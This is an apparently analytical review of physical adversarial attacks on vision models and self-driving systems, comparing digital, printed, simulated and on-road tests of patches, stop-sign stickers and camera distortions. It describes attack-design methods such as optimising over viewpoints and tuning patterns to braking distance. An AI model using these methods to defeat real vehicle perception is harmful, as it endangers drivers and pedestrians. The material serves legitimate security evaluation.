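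*ImageNet-Patch* provides some evidence against relying on digital tests to check a defence. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *PBCAT* that a defence that holds up digitally should do at least as well in the physical world, because attacks usually succeed less often there. Digital tests would be a safe check if realistic conditions always weakened attacks.

*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides ten patches that push an image classifier towards a chosen label, such as "banana" or "cup". The researchers pasted each patch onto 5,000 images and tested 127 classifiers on the resulting 50,000. A tester can use these ready-made patches to check a new model quickly, without computing a new attack. The result is only approximate, because the researchers optimised the patches on three older models and an attack designed for the new model could be stronger.

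They also printed the patches, placed them on a joystick, a sandal and a lemon, and took 90 photographs. Against the three models used to make the patches, the average success rate fell from 43% in the digital test to 23% in the photographs. Against 12 other models, the average rose slightly, from 4.3% to 6.4%, and the rate increased for eight of them. The digital test therefore overstated the danger to the first three models but may have understated it for the other 12. The evidence for the second effect is weak, because the test used only three objects and two successful photographs are enough to produce a rate of 2.2%.

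The benchmark can also understate the danger to anyone who needs the right answer, because it counts an attack as successful only if the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label, rather than any wrong label. One adversarially trained classifier gave the chosen label on only 0.5% of the digital images, but the patches reduced its accuracy from 62.5% to 49.5%.

### Later tests of defences

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 patched images. Most of these defences try to find a patch and remove it before the detector processes the image. Under attack and without a defence, the detectors had an average precision of 30.7 at finding people. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5, and PAD raised it to 76.1.

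Zheng and colleagues then took 540 images of 30 printed patches, varying the light, distance and angle. Most defences that had worked well digitally also worked well on these images, but many of the other defences overtook PAD. PAD could still remove the patches, but it often mistook people for patches. A digital test that measured only how well PAD found patches would not have revealed this failure.

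The results were worse under adaptive attacks, which could "substantially bypass existing defenses", although PAD held up relatively well. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its large, complex model, which makes it hard for an attacker to calculate how to improve the patch, though another way of optimising the patch might succeed.

This benchmark supports the view in REAP that defences can greatly reduce the success of existing patches, but it gives less reason for optimism about defences in general. It doesn't directly contradict REAP's result for adversarial training, which was not among the 11 defences tested. Hingun and colleagues had already optimised their patches against the defended detectors, so the patches' low success rates did not depend on the attacker ignoring the defence.

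In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that one set of printed clothes defeated all nine defences they tested. One of these defences was a detector adversarially trained on faint noise across the whole image, not on patches. The defence that did best against computer-rendered versions of the clothes ranked fifth against the printed ones.

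Li and colleagues trained a detector on patches and found that this alone gave no protection. Under a patch attack, its average precision at finding people was 35.4, compared with 37.3 for an undefended detector. Adding faint noise across the whole image during training raised the score to 72.8, and choosing the most vulnerable parts of each patch area raised it to 77.6. Their training procedure differed from REAP's, so this is not a failed replication. Adversarial training on patches may also work better for traffic signs, which are flat and rigid and come in a few standard shapes, than for people, who vary in pose and clothing.

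## Printed objects, and what a failed attack shows

A printed patch may look different to a camera than it does in a digital rendering, however careful the rendering is. Testers can check this by filming the print, but they can film only the attacks that exist at the time. In 2017, a group of researchers overlooked this limitation and drew the wrong conclusion from valid measurements.

### The July 2017 test

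Researchers had already shown that a photograph of a printed adversarial image could still fool a classifier, but they had taken those photographs from close up. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested what happens when the distance changes, as it does when a car approaches a sign. They cropped the stop signs out of 100 street photographs and altered each one by three standard methods so that a version of YOLO would miss it. They printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which for such small signs corresponds to a few metres on the road. Each photograph was one trial. The table shows how often YOLO still found a stop sign:

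| Printed sign | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast sign method (one large step) | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method (many small steps) | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS method (searches for a small change) | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 m, two of the methods cut detection roughly in half. At 1.5 m, none made a noticeable difference. YOLO detected only 28% of the clean signs at that distance, but a perfect attack would have lowered that to zero, so these patterns did fail.

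The digital results also need to be compared with those for clean signs. On the cropped image files, YOLO found at most 3% of the altered signs, but it found only 11% of the clean ones, probably because cropping had removed the background that helps it recognise a sign. It would therefore probably have missed most of the altered signs even without the attacks.

Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a webcam on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames per second. They give no success rate for these drives, but report that YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. It labelled one of them a sports ball in two frames and was right in the rest. They argue that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames, and conclude that "we might not need to worry" in many real circumstances, which is a more cautious claim than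 the paper's title makes.

They thought that distance defeated the attacks because the camera could no longer resolve the fine patterns, but one attack with coarser patterns became stronger with distance. They had made these patterns by altering 30 signs to fool a separate sign classifier. With the fast sign method, YOLO found 47% of the altered prints at half a metre and 7% at 1.5 m, compared with 67% and 30% of the clean prints. An attacker might therefore be able to choose a pattern to suit the range.

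The paper also acknowledges that its way of attacking YOLO was "not an ideal method". The attack pushed all of the detector's outputs towards zero, including the box positions, instead of concentrating on the probability of a stop sign. The paper leaves open whether anyone could construct an attack that works under most viewing conditions.

### Optimising over many viewpoints

Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, published by OpenAI, and agreed that ordinary attacks are fragile. A classifier labelled an altered picture of a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the right answer. The attack had been optimised for one exact arrangement of pixels, which even a slight zoom changes.

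The solution was to optimise for many arrangements at once. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this expectation over transformations and wrote it as

$$\max_{\hat{x}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y}\mid t(\hat{x}))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $\hat{x}$ the altered one and $\hat{y}$ the label the attacker wants. $T$ is a set of transformations, such as rotations, zooms and changes of brightness, and $t$ is one drawn at random. No pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. At each step, the program draws some random transformations and calculates how to change the picture to make the attack work better under each. It then averages those changes and changes the picture slightly in the average direction. A change that helps at one zoom but hurts at others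 mostly cancels out, while one that helps at all of them accumulates.

In Athalye and Sutskever's test, the altered cat picture had to be classified as an oil filter at any zoom between 1× and 5×. An ordinary attack worked only at 1×. An attack optimised for five fixed zooms worked at those zooms but failed in between. The new method worked over the whole range. They also printed their pictures and filmed them with a phone from various distances and angles. They report that the attack still worked, but give no success rate.

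This showed that a moving camera is not a defence in itself, but the target was a classifier, so it remained unproven that a printed object could fool a detector. The method also covers only the transformations in $T$, so a pattern may still fail at an angle the attacker left out.

### From "(currently)" to success

In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) examined stop signs that Evtimov and colleagues had altered with posters and stickers. The altered signs had fooled a classifier from many distances and angles, including from a moving car, but Evtimov and colleagues had first cropped each picture to the sign and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels. Lu and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same material. Both found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found the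 altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no rates, on the grounds that the effects were too strong to need significance tests.

Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are imprecise, so an attack must also work when the sign is off-centre. This is a good reason to expect detectors to be harder to fool, but Lu and colleagues tested patterns designed for classifiers. The paper's claim was narrower than the one in July. They said there was no evidence yet of a printed object that could fool a detector, but did not claim that detectors were immune.

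Two months later the same group produced that evidence. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the eight corners of the sign in every frame, which let them map a single pattern onto all the signs at the right size and angle. They adjusted the pattern to lower Faster R-CNN's highest stop-sign score, averaged over the training frames. This method also optimises over viewpoints, but it uses real footage instead of random transformations.

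They made three patterns, the third with far more optimisation steps and a much more extreme appearance. They stuck prints of them to a real stop sign and filmed them from a passing car, with an ordinary stop sign nearby as a control. The table shows the number of frames in which Faster R-CNN found a stop sign:

| Pattern | Pasted into video frames | Printed | Ordinary sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
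| First | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked almost perfectly in the digital test, but in print only the third clearly beat the control. Its success depended heavily on the background. Against trees, Faster R-CNN found the printed sign in 13 of 77 frames and the ordinary one in 71 of 77. Against the sky, the counts were 65 of 132 and 80 of 128. Lu and colleagues suspect that poor contrast with the trees helped the attack.

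The first two patterns had some success, although the totals make them look like complete failures. In one set of distant frames against trees, the detector found the first pattern in 2 of 17 frames and the ordinary sign in 16 of 17. The ordinary signs were also harder to detect because they were smaller, at 20 inches across compared with 30. Using 30-inch ordinary signs as the control would probably have made all three attacks look stronger.

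The third pattern also had some success against YOLO, which detected the printed sign in 105 of 209 frames. This is weaker evidence because the paper does not report how often YOLO detected the ordinary sign.

The July measurements were accurate for the attacks that existed then, and Athalye and Sutskever confirmed that those attacks were fragile. It was a mistake to treat the measurements as evidence of the detectors' robustness, which depends on the best attack available. The July test included no attack optimised for a moving camera. Between October and December the attacks improved, while the targets were still standard versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

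The December paper also reports that a pattern confined to part of the sign, as a sticker would be, fooled the detector only occasionally. That result did not rule out sticker attacks. In July 2018, Eykholt and colleagues reported stickers that fooled Faster R-CNN in most indoor frames.

### A success that shrank outdoors

Eykholt and colleagues also printed a full-size poster of an altered stop sign and laid it over a real one. Like the stickers, the poster was designed for YOLO v2, which missed it in 85.6% of frames in a laboratory and 72.5% outdoors. Faster R-CNN missed it in 189 of 220 frames (85.9%) in the laboratory and 84 of 209 (40.2%) outdoors. The two detectors seemed equally vulnerable in the laboratory and differed widely only outdoors.

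Each figure comes from several seconds of video, so the 40.2% is not the poster's general success rate outdoors. The tables also give no miss rate for an unaltered sign in the same places. If Faster R-CNN would have missed an unaltered sign in some of the same frames, the poster caused the miss in fewer than 40.2% of frames. Still, the smaller figure does not make the attack a failure, because the poster was made for another detector and fooled Faster R-CNN in many frames.

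Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, filmed an ordinary stop sign alongside their altered ones. They used expectation over transformations to attack the Faster R-CNN detector, changing only the red parts of the sign. They designed one sign to be detected as a person, another as a sports ball, and a third as anything except a stop sign. They photographed each from 15 positions indoors, then drove towards it across a car park at 5 to 15 mph. The detector recognised the three altered signs in 1 of 405, 0 of 445 and 0 of 367 frames, and the ordinary sign in every frame.

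The third sign did better on the drive than indoors, where it fooled the detector from only 11 of the 15 positions. Two of its four indoor failures were at angles of 45° and 60°, which a driver heading towards a sign would rarely see. All three signs failed at 60°, which Chen and colleagues attribute to not having simulated such sharp angles during the optimisation. The other two failures were from straight ahead, at 25 and 40 feet, and are harder to reconcile with the perfect result on the drive. An attack can therefore do better outdoors than in the laboratory, depending on which distances, angles and lighting conditions each test includes.

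Near-perfect success against one detector also did not reliably carry over to others. When Chen and colleagues gave the indoor photographs of the third sign to seven other models, six recognised the sign in all 15 photographs and the seventh recognised it in 12. The sign designed to look like a person worked better against these models, and two of the seven recognised it in only one or two photographs.

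### Digital and printed rates for the same patch

Some recent papers still give readers no way to compare digital results with printed ones. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, present AdvAD, a patch optimised on two detectors together so that it will transfer to other detectors. On one set of image files, it lowered YOLOv5's average precision to 23.6, compared with 58.9 for a plain grey patch. The paper also reports "high attack success rates" for printed patches, but supports this with pictures and gives no rate.

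In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) designed a patch for each of seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, to make an image classifier output a label they chose. They printed the patches and took about 300 photographs per object. For the digital version, they pasted the patch onto a computer reconstruction of the clean scene, adjusted to match the camera's position. The attack succeeded in 51.7% of the digital images and 45.3% of the photographs.

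These averages are fairly close, but the results differ much more at particular distances and angles. From less than 1 m away and at an angle of more than 45°, the patches succeeded in 59.9% of digital images and 0.2% of photographs. Yuan and Zhang explain that a digitally pasted patch can still look as if it faces the camera, while a real one becomes too foreshortened to work. From more than 3 m away and nearly straight on, the patches succeeded less often in digital images (13.9%) than in photographs (24.7%).

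They divided the photographs into eight combinations of distance and angle. The digital test understated the danger in six of them, and overstated it on average only because its errors in the other two were so large. This is further evidence against assuming, as Li and colleagues did in *PBCAT*, that a defence that works in digital tests will work at least as well against printed attacks.

Seven objects and one classifier are too few to show where digital tests generally go wrong. The printed patches succeeded 66.9% of the time at the same sharp angles but from 1 to 3 m away, so foreshortening alone can't explain the 0.2% success rate at the other distance. Perhaps the photographs at the two distances were mostly of different objects.

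Yuan and Zhang's own method, which builds the patch into a three-dimensional reconstruction, predicted an overall success rate of 46.0%, much closer to the printed patches' actual rate. But for distant, nearly straight-on views, it predicted 42.2%, while the printed patches succeeded 24.7% of the time. Yuan and Zhang therefore restricted their later experiments to shorter distances.

As with the doctored election ballots, the best attack on image files may not be the best one in print. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested two attacks on a detector that views cars from above, a patch on the car's roof and strips laid around the car. On image files, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by 85.5% on average and the roof patch by 72.6%. In print, the roof patch worked better. In two sets of measurements on parked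 cars in sunlight, it reduced confidence by 75% and 71%, while the strips reduced it by 57% and 25%.

Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to the roof patch being more consistently visible. However, their digital ranking depends on the measure. A lower average precision means a stronger attack, and the roof patch was already slightly stronger by that measure on image files, at 6.0 compared with 7.5. A tester who ranked the patches by average precision would have correctly predicted which one worked better in print.

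### What controlled filming can establish

Filming an altered sign beside an ordinary one, as a control, can prove that an attack works. If the detector repeatedly misses the altered sign but finds the ordinary one, as in the *ShapeShifter* drives, poor light or a bad camera can't explain the misses. Without the control, a tester can't tell how many misses the attack caused. The control should also match the altered sign in size and position, which the December 2017 control did not.

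Filming an attack under systematically varied conditions can also show when it works. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), for example, reports 20 trials of a printed 24 cm patch at each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked best from 1 to 1.5 m away. That could matter for a doorway camera, but a moving car would have to start braking much further away, so success at 1.5 m is little evidence of danger on the road.

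A success rate from filming does not show how often the attack would cause a failure in a deployed system, because the researcher chooses the distances, the weather and the number of frames, and puts up the adversarial sign in every trial. To estimate that rate, we would also need to know how often each condition occurs and how often anyone puts up such a sign.

An attacker may also prefer a simpler method. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it over takes much less effort and expertise than making an adversarial pattern. Wind also blows signs down, and some junctions that should have a stop sign have none. A self-driving car therefore has to handle a missing sign safely, and if it can, hiding the sign from its detector may do little harm.

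## Closed-loop tests of complete driving systems

Few researchers have tested how an attack affects a vehicle's driving. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) filtered 9,748 search results by venue and relevance and kept 21 papers that measured an attack's effect on a whole vehicle, mostly in simulation. It excluded some papers that claimed a real-world evaluation but had only taken pictures with a camera mounted on a car. It also found a lack of research on why some attacks on a model never cause the vehicle to fail.

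### Detector errors that did not become driving errors

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested five attack-detector pairs. The attacks were the 2018 stickers, SIB and a 2022 method called FTE. Their simulated car stopped in every run with the 2018 stickers. The table shows how often each detector missed the attacked sign and an unaltered one, averaged over the nine distance bands from 45 m to 4 m.

| Attack | Detector | Attacked sign missed | Unaltered sign missed |
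|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

None of these attacks made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs of each pair at each speed. The car's planner came from Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system.

Like the stickers, the other attacks worked at the wrong distances. Between 15 and 20 m, just before a car at 30 mph had to brake, YOLO v3 still detected the sign altered by the SIB attack in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker confirmed the sign in time. Beyond 25 m the attack hid the sign completely, but YOLO v3 rarely detected even an unaltered sign at that range.

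The result is less general than it looks. The paper's later tables include only settings in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, and they leave out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. This implies that the car sometimes failed to stop for an unaltered sign in those settings, but the first results list no such violations at any speed. Some failures without an attack would be unsurprising, because YOLO v2 never detected an unaltered sign from beyond 20 m, about the distance the car needs to stop at 35 mph. Without those settings, 110 of the 150 attacked runs remain. Even with no violations in ten runs, the violation rate in any one setting could be as high as 26% (95% upper bound).

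The results also depend on how hard the car brakes. The stopping distances of 15 m at 30 mph and 20 m at 35 mph require hard braking, about 6 m/s². When Wang, Luo and colleagues limited the braking to 3.4 m/s², the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs at 35 mph, depending on the tracker's settings. They give no violation rate for an unaltered sign under this gentler braking, so the attack may not have caused all of these violations.

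The result also does not extend to pedestrians. An existing attack, a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern, made the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average across three detectors and three speeds. At 35 mph, the rate was 60% with YOLO v5 and 100% with YOLO v2. The researchers pasted the pattern into real video instead of printing it, so these rates may overstate the danger from a real shirt. They also did not report a collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes.

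### Attacks designed around the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed the attacks to suit the driving system, a method they call SysAdv. Earlier attacks had optimised each pattern over many sizes of sign, drawn uniformly, which does not match what a moving car sees. If a sign of width $L$ is at distance $D$ from a camera with focal length $f$, its width in the image is

$$s=\frac{fL}{D}$$

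A car at constant speed spends equal time on every metre of road. If a sign is 30 pixels wide at 40 m, it grows to 60 pixels over the next 20 m and to 120 pixels over the 10 m after that. The car therefore records many more frames of a small sign than of a large one. In general, the frequency of each size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$, and the first change in SysAdv is to sample sizes with this frequency.

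The second change is to optimise the pattern only for distances that can affect whether the car stops. These run from the braking distance to the distance at which the detector starts to find an unaltered sign. Attacks are easier to optimise over a narrower range, so this can make the pattern stronger within it.

The table shows the number of violations in ten runs, using newly printed signs:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | New sizes only | New range only | Both changes |
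|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

With both changes, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 72%. The single violation with YOLO v5 at 25 mph required an extra penalty on abrupt changes between pixels. Without that penalty, the attack hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 m, and the car always stopped.

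The first row shows that the average miss rate is a poor predictor of violations. Changing only the sizes raised the 2018 stickers' average from 71.2% to 74.2%, but violations went from none to nine in ten. The extra misses came at distances where the car still had room to stop, which takes about 10 m at 25 mph. The miss rate rose from 65.4% to 99.3% between 15 and 20 m, and from 23.8% to 51.2% between 10 and 15 m. The average rose only slightly because the stickers became less effective at 4 to 5 m, where the car could no longer have stopped in time.

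The original zeros therefore applied only to attacks designed to fool a detector. Other researchers had already attacked a whole driving function. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* describes road patches that made an automated lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react.

SysAdv assumes a well-informed attacker. Wang, Luo and colleagues had full access to the detector and used the simulated car's braking distance. They say the effect on real driving systems is unclear. An attacker who doesn't know which car will pass would have to cover a wider range of distances, which would probably weaken the pattern.

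### Isolated misses and runs of misses

Wang, Luo and colleagues made the simulator delete correct detections at random to match the detection rates measured on film. If an attack had succeeded in 60% of the filmed frames in a distance band, each simulated frame in that band had a 60% chance of losing its detection, regardless of what happened in the previous frame.

With the settings the study took from Apollo, the tracker starts to follow an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row, so the spacing of the misses matters. Suppose an attack hides the sign in half of all frames. If the frames are independent, any given six frames in a row will all be misses 1.6% of the time. If the result tends to persist from one frame to the next, the figure could be as high as 50%. Random deletion would then understate the danger, because real misses would make the tracker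 lose the sign more often.

The error may go the other way for a very strong attack. If the attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, the chance of four detections in a row is 0.01% when frames are independent but could be as high as 10% when detections cluster. A few clustered detections could be enough for the car to stop. The violation rates of zero and 100% may therefore both be too extreme.

There is good reason to expect detector errors to cluster. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) reports that modern detectors naturally miss or misclassify objects for several time steps in a row. *EMPERROR* (2024), which trains a model to imitate a detector's mistakes, treats random deletion at a fixed rate as a simple baseline. Such deletion cannot reproduce errors that depend on other objects in the scene.

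The same simulator allows a better test. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* generated misses with a two-state Markov chain, a random process that switches between "detected" and "missed". One setting controls the overall share of missed frames, and another the average time spent in each state, up to ten seconds. Running the stop-sign attacks this way would show how much the violation rates depend on how much the missed frames cluster. Wang, Luo and colleagues report only the rates in each band, so readers can't work out how long the filmed misses lasted.

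Deleting detections also leaves out position errors, which can occur even when the detector finds the object in every frame. *The missing link* gives the example of a car that repeatedly misjudges where an oncoming vehicle is, estimates the vehicle's speed wrongly and turns left in front of it.

### Attacks on end-to-end systems

The systems discussed so far are modular, with a separate detector, tracker, planner and controller. An end-to-end system uses one trained model to turn sensor data into a path or steering commands. It has no separate tracker to fill in missed frames, so the reason the stop-sign attacks failed may not apply to it.

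*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the simulator CARLA. Both systems use cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The three attacks altered only the camera images. The first blurred them, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. The second added coloured strips, imitating electromagnetic interference with the camera's circuits. The third changed pixels slightly to make detectors report objects that aren't there.

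The researchers measured performance with CARLA's driving score. It starts from the percentage of the route completed and multiplies it by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores $100\times0.6^2=36$. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. The table shows some of the scores when the attack altered every frame, every fourth frame, or every eleventh frame, which is about twice a second:

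| System and attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Transfuser, false objects (weaker version) | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser, strong interference | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser, blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Interfuser, false objects (weaker version) | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Interfuser, strong interference | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

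The drop of up to 99% that Sahu and colleagues report covers two different outcomes. With constant blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. With constant strong interference, it committed no offences but got stuck after about 3 m, or 0.26% of the 1,130 m route. Getting stuck there makes the car useless, but it is far less dangerous than crashing repeatedly.

Constant blur clearly stopped both systems from driving properly. The other results are harder to interpret because they are inconsistent. Altering fewer frames sometimes did more harm, and Interfuser scored higher under three of the interference attacks than with no attack at all. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion happens to cover something important. Chance could also explain the results, since they used one route and report no repeated runs, although they note that the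 simulator is partly random and that a tiny change in steering can alter how the surrounding traffic behaves.

In its baseline run, without an attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74% of the route, but it finished the route in 16 of the 18 attacked runs. The attacks may have made it less cautious, or the baseline run may have been unlucky. Repeating the baseline ten times would help show which.

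These results don't contradict the stop-sign study. A sticker changes part of one sign, which the car sees for a few seconds, while these attacks changed whole images throughout the drive. Sahu and colleagues also added the distortions in software, so their scores are evidence of how a corrupted camera would affect the driving, but not of how easily someone could corrupt a moving car's cameras.

Newer driving models also fail in closed-loop tests. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model for driving that produces reasoning as well as a path. Attacks aimed at the path succeeded 72.0% of the time against the first version and 48.0% against the second. The paper analyses the effects on safety separately, so a successful attack didn't necessarily cause a crash. Some drives were unsafe even without an attack, and in those the attacks tended to make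 the car leave its lane or the road sooner.

### Does a simulated car drive like a real one?

All of these driving results come from simulators. Even a realistic simulated attack may not have the same result on the road if the simulated car behaves differently from a real one. Researchers can check for such differences without an attack by giving a real and a simulated car the same task.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a full-size car in simulation and on a Californian test track. They built a virtual copy of the track in the simulator that Wang, Luo and colleagues later used, and searched the simulation for safe and unsafe encounters with a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing the road. They then repeated selected cases on the real track with a dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe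 on the track, and the car hit the dummy in at least one run. The track tests confirmed 93.3% of the cases that were safe in simulation.

This result is encouraging, but it covers one manoeuvre at one junction, and the researchers chose which cases to repeat. The simulator's share of correct predictions could be different with another mix of cases.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four ways of testing a small model car on indoor tracks to find the causes of such differences. In simulation, both the car and its surroundings were virtual. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car drove on the real track but received only rendered sensor data. In mixed reality, it received real sensor data with rendered obstacles added. In the real tests, everything was physical. A motion-capture system tracked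 the car and kept the virtual and real positions aligned.

The tests covered two driving systems. The end-to-end system, a neural network trained on about 50 laps in the first room, steered from camera images. The modular system found obstacles by grouping neighboring lidar points, then planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

On an easy track, where obstacles stood on straight sections, both systems passed every run in all four set-ups. The differences appeared on a harder track, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and in a second room that the end-to-end system had never seen. The table shows the failures:

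| Test | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder track, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder track, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the harder track, the end-to-end system failed more often in simulation than in reality, while the modular system failed less often. A developer choosing between them in simulation would have picked the modular system, which failed half its real runs, over the end-to-end system, which passed all of its real runs. In the new room, the end-to-end system instead failed less often in simulation than in reality. No single correction factor could convert these simulated failure rates into real ones.

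### Tracing the failures to perception

The modular system failed on the real track either because it detected the obstacles poorly or because the car didn't follow its planned path. To find out which, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed the lidar and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then passed all eight runs. The simulated car again passed all eight, and the gap between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The planner and the steering could therefore handle the track, and the failures came from perception. The simulation hadn't reproduced these failures because its lidar data were too clean.

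This method doesn't work for the end-to-end system, which has no separate step at which to supply the positions, but the vehicle-in-the-loop tests provide similar evidence. The simulated car moved quite differently from the real one. In one set of tests, it travelled 30% further with the same throttle, and its left turns were 45% tighter. Using the real car removed nearly all of these errors, but the end-to-end system still failed all five runs on the harder track. It stopped failing only when it received real camera images.

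The network was trained on real images, so rendered ones were unlike its training data. On a scale where 1 means two images are identical, rendered images of the obstacles scored 0.21 for similarity to the real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The new room probably caused the opposite error because the simulation left out its cluttered background, which impaired the network's performance in the real test.

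Mixed reality matched the physical tests best because it kept the real car and nearly all of the real sensor data. Its success is less surprising given that only the obstacles were virtual. Every run needs a physical car, a track and a tracking system, so mixed reality can't replace the thousands of runs possible in simulation. The rendered obstacles were also less accurate when they were far away or near the edge of the image.

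Mixed reality would have a further limitation for testing attacks. A rendered sticker added to a real camera image has never been printed or photographed, so the test would share a weakness of the digital tests described earlier. A physical sticker avoids this. In *METADV*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a platform that can run attacks in simulation and then on real vehicles, including five commercial models, but they report no success rates.

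If perception is the main source of error, Wang, Luo and colleagues were right to take their detection rates from video of real signs. *AD²* used rendered images, which suit systems trained in the same simulator but provide less evidence about a car trained on real roads.

### How far the model car's results extend

The samples in the model-car study are small. If the end-to-end system had the same failure rate in simulation and in reality, a split as extreme as five failures against none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The figure is about 8% for the modular system's split of none of eight against four of eight, and 10% for the new room's three against none. The evidence for the modular system is stronger than the 8% suggests, because the mixed-reality car hit obstacles at the same place as the real one and using the true positions removed the failures. But the failure rates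 are rough estimates. Lambertenghi and colleagues also repeated the real runs until at least four had succeeded, so the number of runs depended on the results.

The car was also small and slow, which further limits the comparison. It drove at around 0.6 m/s, slower than walking pace, and stopped within about 18 cm in the braking tests. For a full-size car at 35 mph, a small error in the simulated brakes or tyres could determine whether the car stops before the line, so errors in simulating movement may matter much more than in these tests. The simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic either, which may have exaggerated the role of perception. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but of a different magnitude.

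## Tests on production cars

Tests on production cars don't depend on a simulator, but the first ones covered only one or two car models each. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. Altered speed-limit signs fooled the reader consistently in real driving, although the researchers did not know how the reader worked.

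In 2020 the security company McAfee reported a test on older and newer hardware. Its researchers had designed stickers that made a laboratory classifier, fed by a webcam, misread a 35 mph sign. Similar stickers worked on two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras. The researchers then used fewer stickers to see when the attack would fail, and found that one small piece of black tape still made the car read 35 mph as 85 mph. The webcam classifier had needed four stickers, so the laboratory test had understated the danger to these cars. A car with one early version of Tesla's cruise control started to accelerate towards 85 mph before the researchers braked.

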